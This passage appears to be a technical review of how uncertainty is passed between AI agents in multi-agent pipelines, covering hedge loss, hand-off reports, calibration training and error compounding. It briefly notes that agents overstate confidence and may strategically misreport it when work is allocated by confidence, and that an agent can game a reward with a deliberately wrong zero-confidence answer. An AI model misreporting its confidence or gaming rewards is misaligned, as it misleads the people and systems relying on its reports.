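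Carrying earlier agents' uncertainty figures forward helps. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined each agent's own uncertainty with the uncertainty of the messages it had received. The tests used systems of four agents that solved mathematical problems, answered medical questions and wrote code. For the final output, the combined figure had a higher AUROC than the last agent's own figure in 52 of 54 comparisons. The average relative gain was about 6%, but some gains were much larger, such as a rise from 0.60 to 0.79 in one chain answering medical questions.

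### Hedges lost in rewriting

An agent can also express doubt in words, but the next agent may rewrite them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how language models change the certainty of scientific and medical text. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped the hedge when paraphrasing a radiology note, which turned a possible sign of chronic lung disease into a definite one. Most of the models tended to make claims sound more certain. When models rewrote a text repeatedly, most of the change in scientific text came with the first rewrite, while in medical text it kept growing. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people do this too, with media reports inflating around 30% of scientific findings.

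*Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed texts through longer chains of AI relays, as in the game of telephone. Two thirds of the tracked details disappeared within 20 relays, and the texts shrank from 195 words to about 50. Places, organisations and key people tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers disappeared quickly. A final version written for a human reader did not restore them.

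In these relays, texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence, so a firm finding could come out weaker and a guess could come out stronger. This may harm a downstream agent as much as general exaggeration would, because if every report sounds moderately confident, the wording no longer helps the agent decide which ones to recheck.

Published papers offer weaker evidence that language models remove hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine learning abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into wide use. Writing habits may have changed for other reasons.

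In the running example, the tester might write, "The unit was active on 34 of 40 dosage sentences and may also respond to recipe quantities." If the summariser shortens this to "The unit detects drug dosages", it drops the caveat about recipe quantities and presents a result from 80 test sentences as a general claim.

A separate model can check for such changes by comparing the summary with its source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this purpose, such as whether the summary omits hedging words, presents a preliminary finding as established, or attributes one study's claim to a broader consensus. The pipeline has to keep the tester's original wording for this check.

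### Four ways of carrying doubt

Shi and colleagues compared four kinds of message by how much of the sender's doubt a receiver could recover. The sender was Qwen-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the questions came from HotpotQA. The researchers withheld the supporting paragraphs, so the model had to write a search query, read the web results and then answer. They sampled 20 answers per question and used semantic entropy to label the question as high or low uncertainty. A downstream predictor then tried to recover that label:

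| What the receiver gets | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and an internal representation | 0.87 | 89% |

The internal representation came from the sender's activations. The simplest way for a pipeline to pass on such information is to convert the activations into a score with a probe, but this reduces them to a single number again. The sender could also add a few vectors to the receiver's input or pass on part of its internal state directly.

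Measured by AUROC, a description in words conveyed noticeably more of the uncertainty than a number did. The accuracy figures are less impressive. In a separate analysis of 600 questions, Shi and colleagues classed between 77% and 82% as highly uncertain, depending on the difficulty level. If the comparison used a similar mix, a receiver that labelled every answer highly uncertain would have been right about 79% of the time, and only the internal representation clearly beat that. In the same analysis, easy questions were highly uncertain about as often as hard ones (78% and 77%), so the receiver could not have relied on the published difficulty ratings instead.

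The experiment tested one small model on one set of questions. Its labels describe how much the model's answers varied, not whether they were correct. The results therefore show that richer messages preserve more of the sender's uncertainty, but not that they reduce errors.

### Arguments for simpler hand-offs

A receiving agent can reassess the risk itself, so it might not need a special message. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* by training estimators to predict, after a run, whether the last of four agents had answered wrongly. One estimator used only that agent's task, role, text and confidence signals. Another also used the upstream messages, the agent's response to them and each upstream agent's estimated risk of error, and it had a higher AUROC than the first in 46 of 54 settings.

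The gain averaged only 0.015 to 0.030 in chains where each agent saw just the previous agent's output, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 where agents could read all earlier outputs. In a simple chain, the receiver's own text was therefore almost as informative. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the gain could differ for stronger agents.

Whether reassessment works depends on what the receiver can add. Ao and colleagues prove that a chain of agents that adds no new information cannot, on average, make better decisions than one ideal decision-maker with the original evidence. If the tester only rereads "drug dosages", it learns nothing about how close the proposer's choice was. An experiment adds new information, and a broad enough one would settle the question whatever the proposer believed. But the tester has a limited number of sentences, and if it doesn't know that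 "recipe quantities" was a close alternative, it may not include any recipes.

Simple scores are also enough for some decisions. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an orchestrator that uses semantic entropy and a related measure to decide when to prompt a worker again, give the task to another worker or delegate it. Ao and colleagues show that if the only choice is between accepting a result and sending it for review, the best policy is to compare the expected loss from each. If accepting a wrong finding carries a loss of 10 and a review carries a loss of 2, the pipeline needs only one number per finding, the probability that it is correct, and should accept the finding when that probability is at least 0.8. It would therefore accept the proposal for unit 12 and review the one for unit 47.

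A single number still isn't enough to choose a remedy. For unit 47, the tester couldn't work out from a probability of 0.36 that the dosages should be compared with the recipes. The effort a review takes may also depend on the kind of doubt, since rerunning a crashed experiment is usually less work than designing a new one.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that internal representations have practical drawbacks. The developer needs access to the model's internals, the sender and receiver have to be compatible, and people can't read the result without a separate summary. Pipelines that combine commercial models from several providers will rarely meet the first two conditions. For most developers, the realistic choice is to pass on a number with structured text.

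Some practitioners would leave out the confidence figure. *Multi-Agent Systems Fail at the Handoff* (2026), a blog post, advises developers to have agents "return evidence, not confidence" in a form that the orchestrator can check. This is sensible advice for any single report, because agents are overconfident about their own work. But an orchestrator that receives hundreds of reports must decide which evidence to check first, and even a poorly calibrated figure can help if it ranks the reports well.

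### Confidence in message standards

Many hand-offs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, which connects agents to tools and data, or Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced by Google, which connects agents to each other. The 2025 versions of both protocols lack a standard field for the probability that a result is correct. An MCP tool can report that a call failed, and an A2A agent can mark a task as completed or failed. The tester could signal that its switching-off experiment crashed, but the proposer would have no standard way to signal a close call.

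Both standards let developers attach their own metadata, so a pipeline can still send a confidence figure. But an agent built by someone else may ignore the figure or interpret it differently. MCP also has an optional "priority" value between 0 and 1 that indicates how important a piece of content is, and a developer could mistake it for confidence. Shi and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be part of the agreed interface between components rather than optional metadata.

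*Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for automotive software in which agents write requirements, components and tests into a shared graph and link the ones that belong together. Each link carries a confidence figure, a written justification, the name of the agent that created it, and a status of pending, validated or conflict.

When a later agent reassesses a link between requirements, the system stores the new figure beside the old one. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the system creates a conflict entry for an engineer to resolve. A pipeline that kept only the latest figure would hide the disagreement.

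### A hand-off report for the running example

The tester's report to the summariser could combine these ideas in eight fields:

| Field | Tester's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The unit is active on most sentences with drug dosages and on far fewer with recipe quantities |
| Probability | 0.7 |
| What would count as correct | On 100 new sentences of each kind, the unit is active on at least 75% of the dosage sentences and at most 35% of the recipe sentences |
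| Evidence with pointers | Active on 34 of 40 dosage sentences (results file, rows 1–40) and 9 of 40 recipe sentences (rows 41–80) |
| Not checked | Whether switching the unit off changes the model's output, because the experiment crashed (error log attached); whether the unit responds to other measurements, such as distances |
| Kind of doubt | Tool failure; missing knowledge about other measurements |
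| Inherited doubts | In ten samples, the proposer named drug dosages six times, any number with a unit of measurement three times and recipe quantities once |
| Suggested next action | Repair and repeat the switching-off experiment, then test 40 sentences containing other measurements |

The claim covers only what the tester measured. A looser claim, such as "the unit detects drug dosages", could lead the summariser to pass on a pattern of activity as an explanation of what the unit does. The probability lets the summariser tell this finding from a firmer one that would otherwise be worded the same.

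Defining "correct" keeps two readers from applying the same 0.7 to different claims. The developer might think that any response to recipes makes the unit unsuitable as an alarm, while the tester accepts some. Without an agreed criterion, nobody could decide whether the claim was right, which is needed to calculate the tester's Brier score.

Pointers to the evidence let a later stage return to the original numbers. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors at the start of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. Later agents turned the false figures into calculations, then into prose and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. If the summariser writes that the unit responds "strongly" to dosages, a reader can't tell from that word whether 34 was a copying error for 24, but can easily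 check using the row numbers.

The list of what the tester did not check prevents readers from assuming that unmentioned checks passed. If the report did not mention the switching-off experiment, the summariser might assume that it had succeeded or that nobody had planned one.

Including the kind of doubt and a suggested action in a report helps the receiving agent avoid the wrong remedy. An orchestrator that sees only the number 0.7 might ask the tester to think again, which would not fix a crashed experiment. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues traced failures at hand-offs to four main types of error: missing data, corrupted information, references whose meaning drifts, and tasks beyond the receiving agent's ability. Their system adds a small module that asks for clarification at the hand-off. A receiver can ask a more useful question if the report identifies what is missing.

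Recording inherited doubts preserves the proposer's uncertainty after the tester accepts the hypothesis. In this example, it also reveals a gap in the testing. The proposer's second most common answer was "any number with a unit of measurement", but the tester compared dosages only with recipes. The entry should name the agent that raised the doubt, so that a later stage doesn't mistake a repeated doubt for a new one.

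The software should copy these fields unchanged to the developer, along with the summariser's prose, because hedges tend to disappear in rewriting. It can also reject a report that leaves a field empty, but it can't check whether the list of unchecked items is complete, because the tester wrote that list itself.

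## How a receiving agent uses upstream confidence

A confidence figure is useful only if the next agent acts differently because of it, for instance by testing unit 47 more thoroughly than unit 12. Language models often follow a report even when their own evidence contradicts it. A misleading report or figure can therefore be worse than none, although in theory extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it.

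In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how an upstream agent's draft answer, given without a confidence figure, affects a downstream agent that has enough evidence to answer alone. Across five downstream models and five sets of questions, the downstream agent could answer 2,667 questions correctly without the draft. After seeing the draft, it got 297 (11%) of these wrong. In the worst combination of model and question set, the share was 32%. In 77 of the 82 failures the researchers examined, the agent had copied the draft's wrong answer. Telling the agent to prioritise its evidence didn't help, and neither did having it answer once before it saw the draft.

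Correct drafts helped about as much as wrong ones hurt, so a pipeline would gain by removing only the wrong ones. Suppose removing a wrong draft gains g points of accuracy on average and removing a correct one costs l points. Removal then pays only if the share of removed drafts that are wrong exceeds

l / (g + l)

On database queries, g was 10.9 and l was about 21, so at least 66% of the removed drafts had to be wrong for removal to break even. On a set of multi-step questions where only 13% of drafts were wrong, the break-even share was 94%. A confidence figure has to be better at identifying errors when the upstream agent is more reliable.

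Models also respond to signs of confidence that contain little information. In *Nudgeability* (2026), inserting a sentence of doubt instead of confidence into a model's reasoning raised the share of problems it delegated to a tool by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Which problems it delegated depended only weakly on whether it could have solved them alone. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) found that more confident agents tend to have more influence on their peers. Yet in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents stated an average confidence of 99.5% for correct answers and 97.2% for wrong ones. Discussion can make confidence even less informative. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended with a correct one.

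### Exchanging probabilities instead of choices

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that two agents can make better decisions by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging their preferred choices. In their simplest example, applied to the pipeline, the proposer and the tester each run one test on a unit, and the unit is suitable as an alarm unless both tests fail. Both fail 22% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 26% of the time.

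If the proposer's test passes, the unit is certainly suitable. If it fails, the unit is still suitable with probability 0.26 / 0.48, or about 0.54. The proposer recommends the unit either way, so the tester learns nothing from the recommendation. A tester whose own test failed also puts the probability at 0.54 and accepts the unit, so the pair is right 78% of the time. If the proposer instead sends its probability, 1 or 0.54, the tester can work out the result of the first test and always decide correctly.

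The main theorem covers several rounds. Two agents hold alternate pieces of evidence b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each +1 or −1. With three pieces, the probability that option 1 is correct is

p = ½ + α₁b₁ + α₂b₁b₂ + α₃b₁b₂b₃

An agent can use each piece only if it knows the product of the earlier ones. With weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and evidence of +1, −1 and +1, the two kinds of exchange go like this:

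| Round | Speaker | If agents send probabilities | If agents send choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent | 0.70 | Option 1 |
| 2 | Second agent | 0.55 | Option 1 |
| 3 | First agent | 0.45 | Option 1 |

The agents that exchange probabilities end at 0.45 and switch to option 2, the best choice given all the evidence. The agents that exchange choices only repeat the option suggested by the first piece of evidence, and with these weights they miss the best choice a quarter of the time. The proof assumes that both agents reason perfectly, know the weights, and can infer the earlier evidence from each probability. A real tester that receives 0.55 from the proposer can't reconstruct the evidence from that number, so the theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict how real agents will perform.

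Bias can remove the advantage. Shi and colleagues model a biased report as

reported figure = ½ + c(pₖ − ½) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − ½)

where pₖ is the speaker's true probability and pₖ₋₁ the previous speaker's. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ pulls the report towards what the previous speaker sent. Suppose the second agent has c = 0.8 and λ = 1. Its honest 0.55 becomes 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.74. The first agent knows that only 0.55 and 0.85 are possible at this point and takes 0.74 to mean 0.85. It then misreads the second piece of evidence and ends at 0.95 instead of 0.45. Smaller biases do no harm in this model, because the receiver still rounds to the right value.

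If someone records how the answers turned out, those records can be used to fit a correction for such a bias. The correction predicts the outcome from both the reported confidence and the previous agent's confidence, because a correction based on the reported confidence alone can't remove the pull towards the previous agent's.

Shi and colleagues tested this on small mazes. Each of two agents saw half the cells, and they took turns for four rounds before every move. Small models trained for the task succeeded more often with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. Adding both biases made performance collapse, and the correction restored nearly all of it.

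General-purpose models gained less. For GPT-5 and two smaller GPT-5.4 models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked slightly better. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right worked about as well as the correction. Only GPT-5 gained more from the correction than from this rule, and the difference was slight. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the mazes rather than from better communication.

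Sending the agent's full response, including its reasoning, brought success close to zero in the two models tested. GPT-5.4-nano could solve over 85% of the mazes when it saw all the cells, so the task was within its ability. So a longer report is not always better, although a maze move is much easier to express as four probabilities than a research finding is.

### Training agents to send and use confidence

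Fan and colleagues trained both sides of the hand-off. In their system, MASCAL, an upstream agent learns to produce a calibrated figure and a downstream agent learns to act on it. Fan and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. **Separate the answer from the assessment.** Each agent first writes a task segment, with its reasoning, searches and answer. It then writes a confidence segment that analyses what could be wrong, without changing the answer.
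2. **Read the confidence from two token scores.** The agent ends with one of two special tokens, H for high or L for low. The software ignores which one it picks and compares the scores, z, that the model gave them: c = σ(z_H − z_L). Scores of 2.0 and 1.15 give σ(0.85), or about 0.70.
3. **Train with three signals.** The task segment earns a reward only for a correct answer in a valid format. The confidence segment earns the Brier-based reward described earlier. A third signal, the calibration loss, adjusts the figure directly with the logarithmic score.
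4. **Freeze the upstream agent.** After training on half the questions, the upstream agent stops learning and writes reports on the other half. The downstream agent trains on these reports, so it meets the errors and confidence figures it will see in use.
5. **Give more weight to tokens that respond to the figure.** The software replaces the upstream confidence with a note that it is unavailable and recalculates the probability of every token the downstream agent wrote. Tokens whose probability changes most count for more in task training.

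Keeping the task reward separate closes the loophole described earlier, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns no task reward.

The weight in the last step is

w = 1 + 0.5(s − s̄), with s = tanh|ln P(with the figure) − ln P(without it)|

where s̄ is the average of s over the run. Suppose the token that starts a new search has a probability of 0.6 when the agent sees a low upstream confidence and 0.2 when the figure is hidden. Then s = tanh(ln 3) = 0.8, and if the average is 0.1, the token's weight is 1.35. A token that doesn't respond to the figure gets 0.95. If the run ends in a correct answer, training therefore reinforces the decision to search more strongly than the words around it.

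All agents started from Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. In sequential hand-off, the upstream agent answered part of a question and the downstream agent completed it. In report fusion, two upstream agents answered the same part. In review, the downstream agent checked a complete solution to a logic or mathematics problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| System | Sequential hand-off | Report fusion | Logic review | Mathematics review |
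|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent trained on the task | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Several agents trained on the task, no confidence | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| MASCAL | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MASCAL, figure hidden in use | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| MASCAL, random figure in use | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| MASCAL, downstream agent trained without the calibration loss | 52.4 | 51.8 | 74.5 | 78.1 |

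Agents that handed work on in sequence without confidence figures did worse than a single agent, but with MASCAL they did better than one. Its downstream agent searched more when upstream confidence was low, and in review it revised more answers.

Hiding the upstream agent's confidence figure lowered performance by 9 points in sequential hand-off but only about 1 in mathematics review, where the downstream agent could check the whole solution itself. Random figures lowered performance in mathematics review by more than 5 points, so an agent that has learned to rely on confidence is better off with no figure than with a meaningless one. Training showed a similar pattern in report fusion, where accuracy without the calibration loss fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of agents that sent no figure.

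The 9-point drop overstates how much the confidence figure helps, because Fan and colleagues removed it from a system trained to depend on it. They also added the components one at a time. In sequential hand-off, calibration training alone raised accuracy from 47.5% to 53.3%, sending the figure raised it to 55.5%, and the extra token weights raised it to 59.0%. About half the gain therefore came from calibration training, without sending the figure. In logic review, calibration training and sending the figure made almost no difference until the token weights trained the downstream agent to use it.

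How the agent produces the figure also matters. When Fan and colleagues had the agents write their confidence as a number instead, accuracy in sequential hand-off was 50.0%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents to state confidence and use it, but in debates where every agent answers the same question. Choi and colleagues showed in 2025 that debate with equal weights leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues prove that weighting answers by confidence raises that belief if more confident answers are more often correct. In their tests, confidence training improved accuracy by roughly 0 to 6 points over a majority vote. When Fan and colleagues applied Zhu and colleagues' method to mathematics review, accuracy was 65.3%, well below the 72.9% of agents that sent no figure. The method's final confidence there had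 an AUROC of only 0.53, so the theorem's condition barely held.

MASCAL also worked in longer chains than it had trained on:

| Question type | Accuracy without confidence | Accuracy with MASCAL | Brier score without confidence | Brier score with MASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 32.4% | 37.9% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Four steps | 17.2% | 20.2% | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The gain in accuracy shrank from 11.5 points in the original hand-off to 3 in the longest chain. The low Brier score on four-step questions is less impressive than it looks, because always stating 20% confidence would have scored 0.16. The stated confidence levels still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

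Fan and colleagues tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters. All agents in a system shared the same base model and had fixed roles. Every question had a known answer, which the training requires. Developers who rent a commercial model usually can't train it this way, but they can repeat the test with hidden and random confidence figures. If the tester does equally well with the proposer's real figures and with shuffled ones, it isn't benefiting from them. If it does better with the figures hidden, the pipeline shouldn't send them.

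### Correcting figures from a track record

A developer who can't retrain the agents can correct their figures as results come in. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, does this for a coordinator that asks several models the same question and chooses between their answers. It keeps a separate record for each model in three bands of stated confidence: low, medium and high. After each outcome o (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), it updates two running averages:

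accuracy ← 0.96 · accuracy + 0.04 · o

mean confidence ← 0.96 · mean confidence + 0.04 · c

The correction multiplies the next stated figure by the model's past accuracy divided by its mean stated confidence. If a model has stated 90% confidence on average but been right 60% of the time, the factor is 0.67 and a new 0.90 becomes 0.60. Older outcomes gradually count for less, so the correction can adapt when the work changes. The averages effectively cover only about the last 25 outcomes, which makes them noisy. For a model that is steadily right 60% of the time, the accuracy estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points.

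When a band contains few outcomes, MARGIN relies more on the model's record across all bands. With n outcomes in the band, the band's own factor gets a weight of n / (n + 100), and the overall factor gets the rest. After 50 outcomes, a band factor of 0.67 and an overall factor of 0.85 combine to about 0.79, so the model's stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.71.

Armstrong tested 18 models on programming tasks, including a difficult set called BigCodeBench. Among pairs of responses to the same task where one was correct and one wrong, the correct response had the higher stated confidence only 42.4% of the time, counting ties as half. A coordinator that chose the more confident response would therefore have done worse than one that chose at random. Models with higher average confidence also tended to be less accurate. The below-chance result may depend on which models are included, since the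 figure for the nine cloud-hosted models was 45.7%, which is not clearly different from chance.

After correction, the more confident response was right in 63.4% of the pairs. Weighting votes by corrected rather than raw confidence raised the share of BigCodeBench tasks solved from 13.9% to 27.9%, and on an easier set from 87.9% to 92.3%. On a third set, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Armstrong did not compare this method with always using the best model, which might be cheaper and more accurate.

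MARGIN was most useful when the work changed. After a switch from easier programming tasks to BigCodeBench, its ECE was 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the raw figures, and it beat all five alternative running corrections. When every method started on BigCodeBench without a history, four of those five did better than MARGIN. This gives developers a reason to try a simpler correction first if the work is stable.

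### When nobody observes the outcomes

MARGIN starts with a factor of 1 and changes it only when outcomes arrive. If nobody ever checks the results, the raw figures pass through unchanged, including any that rank less reliable agents above more reliable ones. In many pipelines, intermediate results go unchecked because a test suite can show whether code works, but no automatic test shows whether a unit really responds to drug dosages.

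Partial checking can also mislead. When Armstrong gave MARGIN feedback only on the model with the highest corrected confidence, its ECE on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34. Models that it seldom selected kept outdated corrections. The same would happen if the developer checked only the proposals that the tester accepted, since the proposer's rejected or low-confidence proposals would never enter the record. Checking a random sample of all proposals avoids this, but it means checking some that the pipeline won't use.

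Agreement between agents is a poor substitute for checking answers against outcomes. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes how agents can influence each other into a shared wrong answer, so the share of votes for that answer overstates its reliability. Peer prediction rewards agents based on how their reports relate to their peers' reports. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) notes that such methods depend on repeated interactions, payoffs or structured incentives and don't extend easily to agents with different knowledge working on long tasks.

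According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a coordinator that allocates work based on agents' reported confidence gives them a reason to misreport it, even if their own estimates are sound. MARGIN's tests avoided this problem because the models kept no memory between tasks and never saw their corrections.

In the running example, the developer could mix in units whose function they already know and use the results to correct the proposer's confidence figures. These units would have to be about as hard to interpret as the unknown ones, or the correction would not apply well to those. Without such units, the tester should treat the proposer's 0.95 as an unverified claim and decide how much to test from the evidence and how serious a mistake would be.

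## How uncertainty combines across stages and across agents

Even if every agent's figures are well calibrated, the developer has to work out how reliable the whole pipeline is. Suppose the proposer, the tester and the summariser each do their part correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all three are correct can range from 70% to 90%, depending on how often their failures coincide. Coinciding failures also matter when several agents answer the same question in parallel, because agents that make the same mistakes can't correct one another.

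### Multiplying along a chain

Let R be the probability that every stage of a pipeline succeeds. The chain rule of probability gives it exactly:

R = P(stage 1 succeeds) · P(stage 2 succeeds | stage 1 did) · P(stage 3 succeeds | stages 1 and 2 did) · …

If every factor is 0.95, a ten-stage pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a twenty-stage pipeline with probability of about 36%. For a ten-stage pipeline to succeed 90% of the time, each factor would have to be about 0.99.

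In the product of stage success rates, every factor after the first is the stage's success rate when all earlier stages were right, which can differ from its overall success rate. Suppose the proposer's hypotheses are right for 80% of units. The tester correctly judges 90% of the right hypotheses but only 40% of the wrong ones, because it tends to approve whatever it receives. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 64%, but the proposer and the tester are both right for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of units.

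Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that the product of calibrated probabilities can be badly calibrated. Two stages each succeed half the time and always report 0.5, so the product of their reported probabilities is 0.25. If both succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads, they succeed together half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never succeed together. The stages report 0.5 in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from their reports alone whether the true probability that both succeed is 0.5 or 0.

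The proposer and the tester would resemble the first case if both read activity from the same file, which sometimes holds data from the wrong layer. They would resemble the opposite case if they competed for a compute budget large enough for only one of them.

For two stages with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

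If two stages each succeed 90% of the time and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. The second stage succeeds in 95% of the cases where the first succeeds and 45% of the cases where it fails, so the chain rule gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

When failures at different stages are positively correlated, the product of the stages' success rates underestimates the pipeline's success rate, because failures tend to occur in the same runs and leave more runs with none. With three or more stages, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the pipeline's success rate, so the developer needs each stage's success rate given that the earlier stages succeeded.

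### How large the error can be

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the product can be from the truth. Write pₖ for the overall success rate of stage k and qₖ for its success rate when all earlier stages have succeeded. For a pipeline of K stages,

|R − p₁p₂…p_K| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_K − p_K|

and each term depends on a correlation:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

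Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all stages before k succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at stage k. In the two-stage example, the limit is 0.05 and the actual error is 0.045.

The limit becomes less useful as runs get longer. Its last factor rises from 0.33 when the earlier stages succeed 90% of the time to 1 when they succeed half the time and 3 when they succeed 10% of the time. In a typical case with 20 steps, the limit exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, so it no longer constrains the probability. The conditional rates also become harder to measure. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps without a failure.

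These formulas assume that no later stage repairs a failure. Many pipelines are designed to break this assumption, for example by letting the tester send a hypothesis back to the proposer. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that handles such loops by treating a run as a series of moves between states. Suppose each test leads to a correct finding 70% of the time, back to the proposer 20% of the time, and to a wrong finding 10% of the time. The probability r of eventually reaching a correct finding satisfies r = 0.7 + 0.2r, so r = 0.875. This calculation assumes the probabilities are the same on every return, which is doubtful if the proposer tends to repeat its mistakes.

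Few researchers have measured how strongly the steps of an agent's run depend on one another. Lin and colleagues did so in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, where they counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the product was too low, as the theory predicts for positive correlation:

| Steps | Product of step success rates | Runs with no wrong step so far | Gap | Limit on the gap |
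|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Part of the gap arises because some games are easier, so every step in them is more likely to be correct. When Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same game, the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct fell from 0.08 to 0.035. The correlation also depends partly on what counts as a correct step, and it rose to 0.40 under a stricter definition that required a step to make progress.

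Errors were less dependent on one another when the steps were largely unrelated. In chains of four unrelated questions, errors were clearly correlated in only one of four conditions, where the model answered math problems in a single shared context. That correlation was only 0.09, and because four conditions were tested, it could be due to chance.

In those chains, overconfidence at single steps shifted the estimate for the whole chain by about 0.47, compared with about 0.05 for dependence between steps. For example, if ten independent stages each report a 0.98 chance of success but succeed 95% of the time, multiplying the reported figures gives 0.82, while the true chance that all ten succeed is 0.60. A developer should therefore correct the figures for individual stages before addressing correlations between them. If enough completed runs are available, it is simpler to measure how often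 the whole pipeline succeeds and fit a correction to that rate.

### Methods that carry uncertainty forward

Several methods replace the simple product with a rule that depends on what happened during the run. SAUP and UProp, both from 2025, apply to a single agent's run. PropUQ-MAS (Liu and colleagues) and IE-Prop (Ganguly and colleagues, October 2026) pass risk from one agent to the next.

| Method | What it needs | What it computes | Output |
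|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | An uncertainty score for each step | A sum weighted by how critical each step is | Risk score for the run |
| UProp | Several sampled decision paths | The uncertainty that each decision adds, given the earlier ones | Reducible uncertainty of the run |
| PropUQ-MAS | Each agent's own uncertainty, and how far it accepts each message | The chance of an error of its own or an accepted one | Risk for each agent |
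| IE-Prop | Each agent's own uncertainty, the text of both messages, and the sender's risk | A baseline adjusted for the exchange between the agents | Risk for each agent |

SAUP learns its weights from the situation at each step, so a doubt about which layer to read could count for more than a doubt about a file name. UProp uses the chain rule for information. If θ stands for whatever the model doesn't know, a₁ to a_T for its decisions, and hₜ₋₁ for the history before step t, then

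I(θ; a₁, …, a_T) = Σₜ I(θ; aₜ | hₜ₋₁)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. UProp estimates each term by sampling alternative paths and comparing the decisions they lead to. Both methods can point to the step where the doubt arose, which a product of confidence figures can't do. Neither gives a probability of success, so a developer would still have to fit their scores to past outcomes.

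Lin and colleagues warn that scores of this kind often depend on the length of the run, so a developer should compare them with the step-number baseline described earlier. Even the simple product of stated step confidences shrinks with every step. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, its AUROC was 0.73, no better than the baseline's.

PropUQ-MAS treats an upstream error as contamination. With a single sender, its rule has roughly this form:

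risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) · (1 − acceptance · sender's risk)

If the tester's own risk of error is 0.1, the proposer's is 0.3, and the tester accepts the proposer's message with probability 0.8, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.32. Under this rule, a less reliable proposer can never make the tester's answer look safer. But if the tester openly rejects a hypothesis that is probably wrong, the proposer's unreliability is a reason to trust the tester.

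IE-Prop allows for both possibilities. It learns two adjustments from past runs with known outcomes: δ₀ for a sender that was right and δ₁ for a sender that was wrong. Since nobody knows during use whether the sender was right, the method weights them by the sender's estimated risk, r:

receiver's risk = σ(b + (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁)

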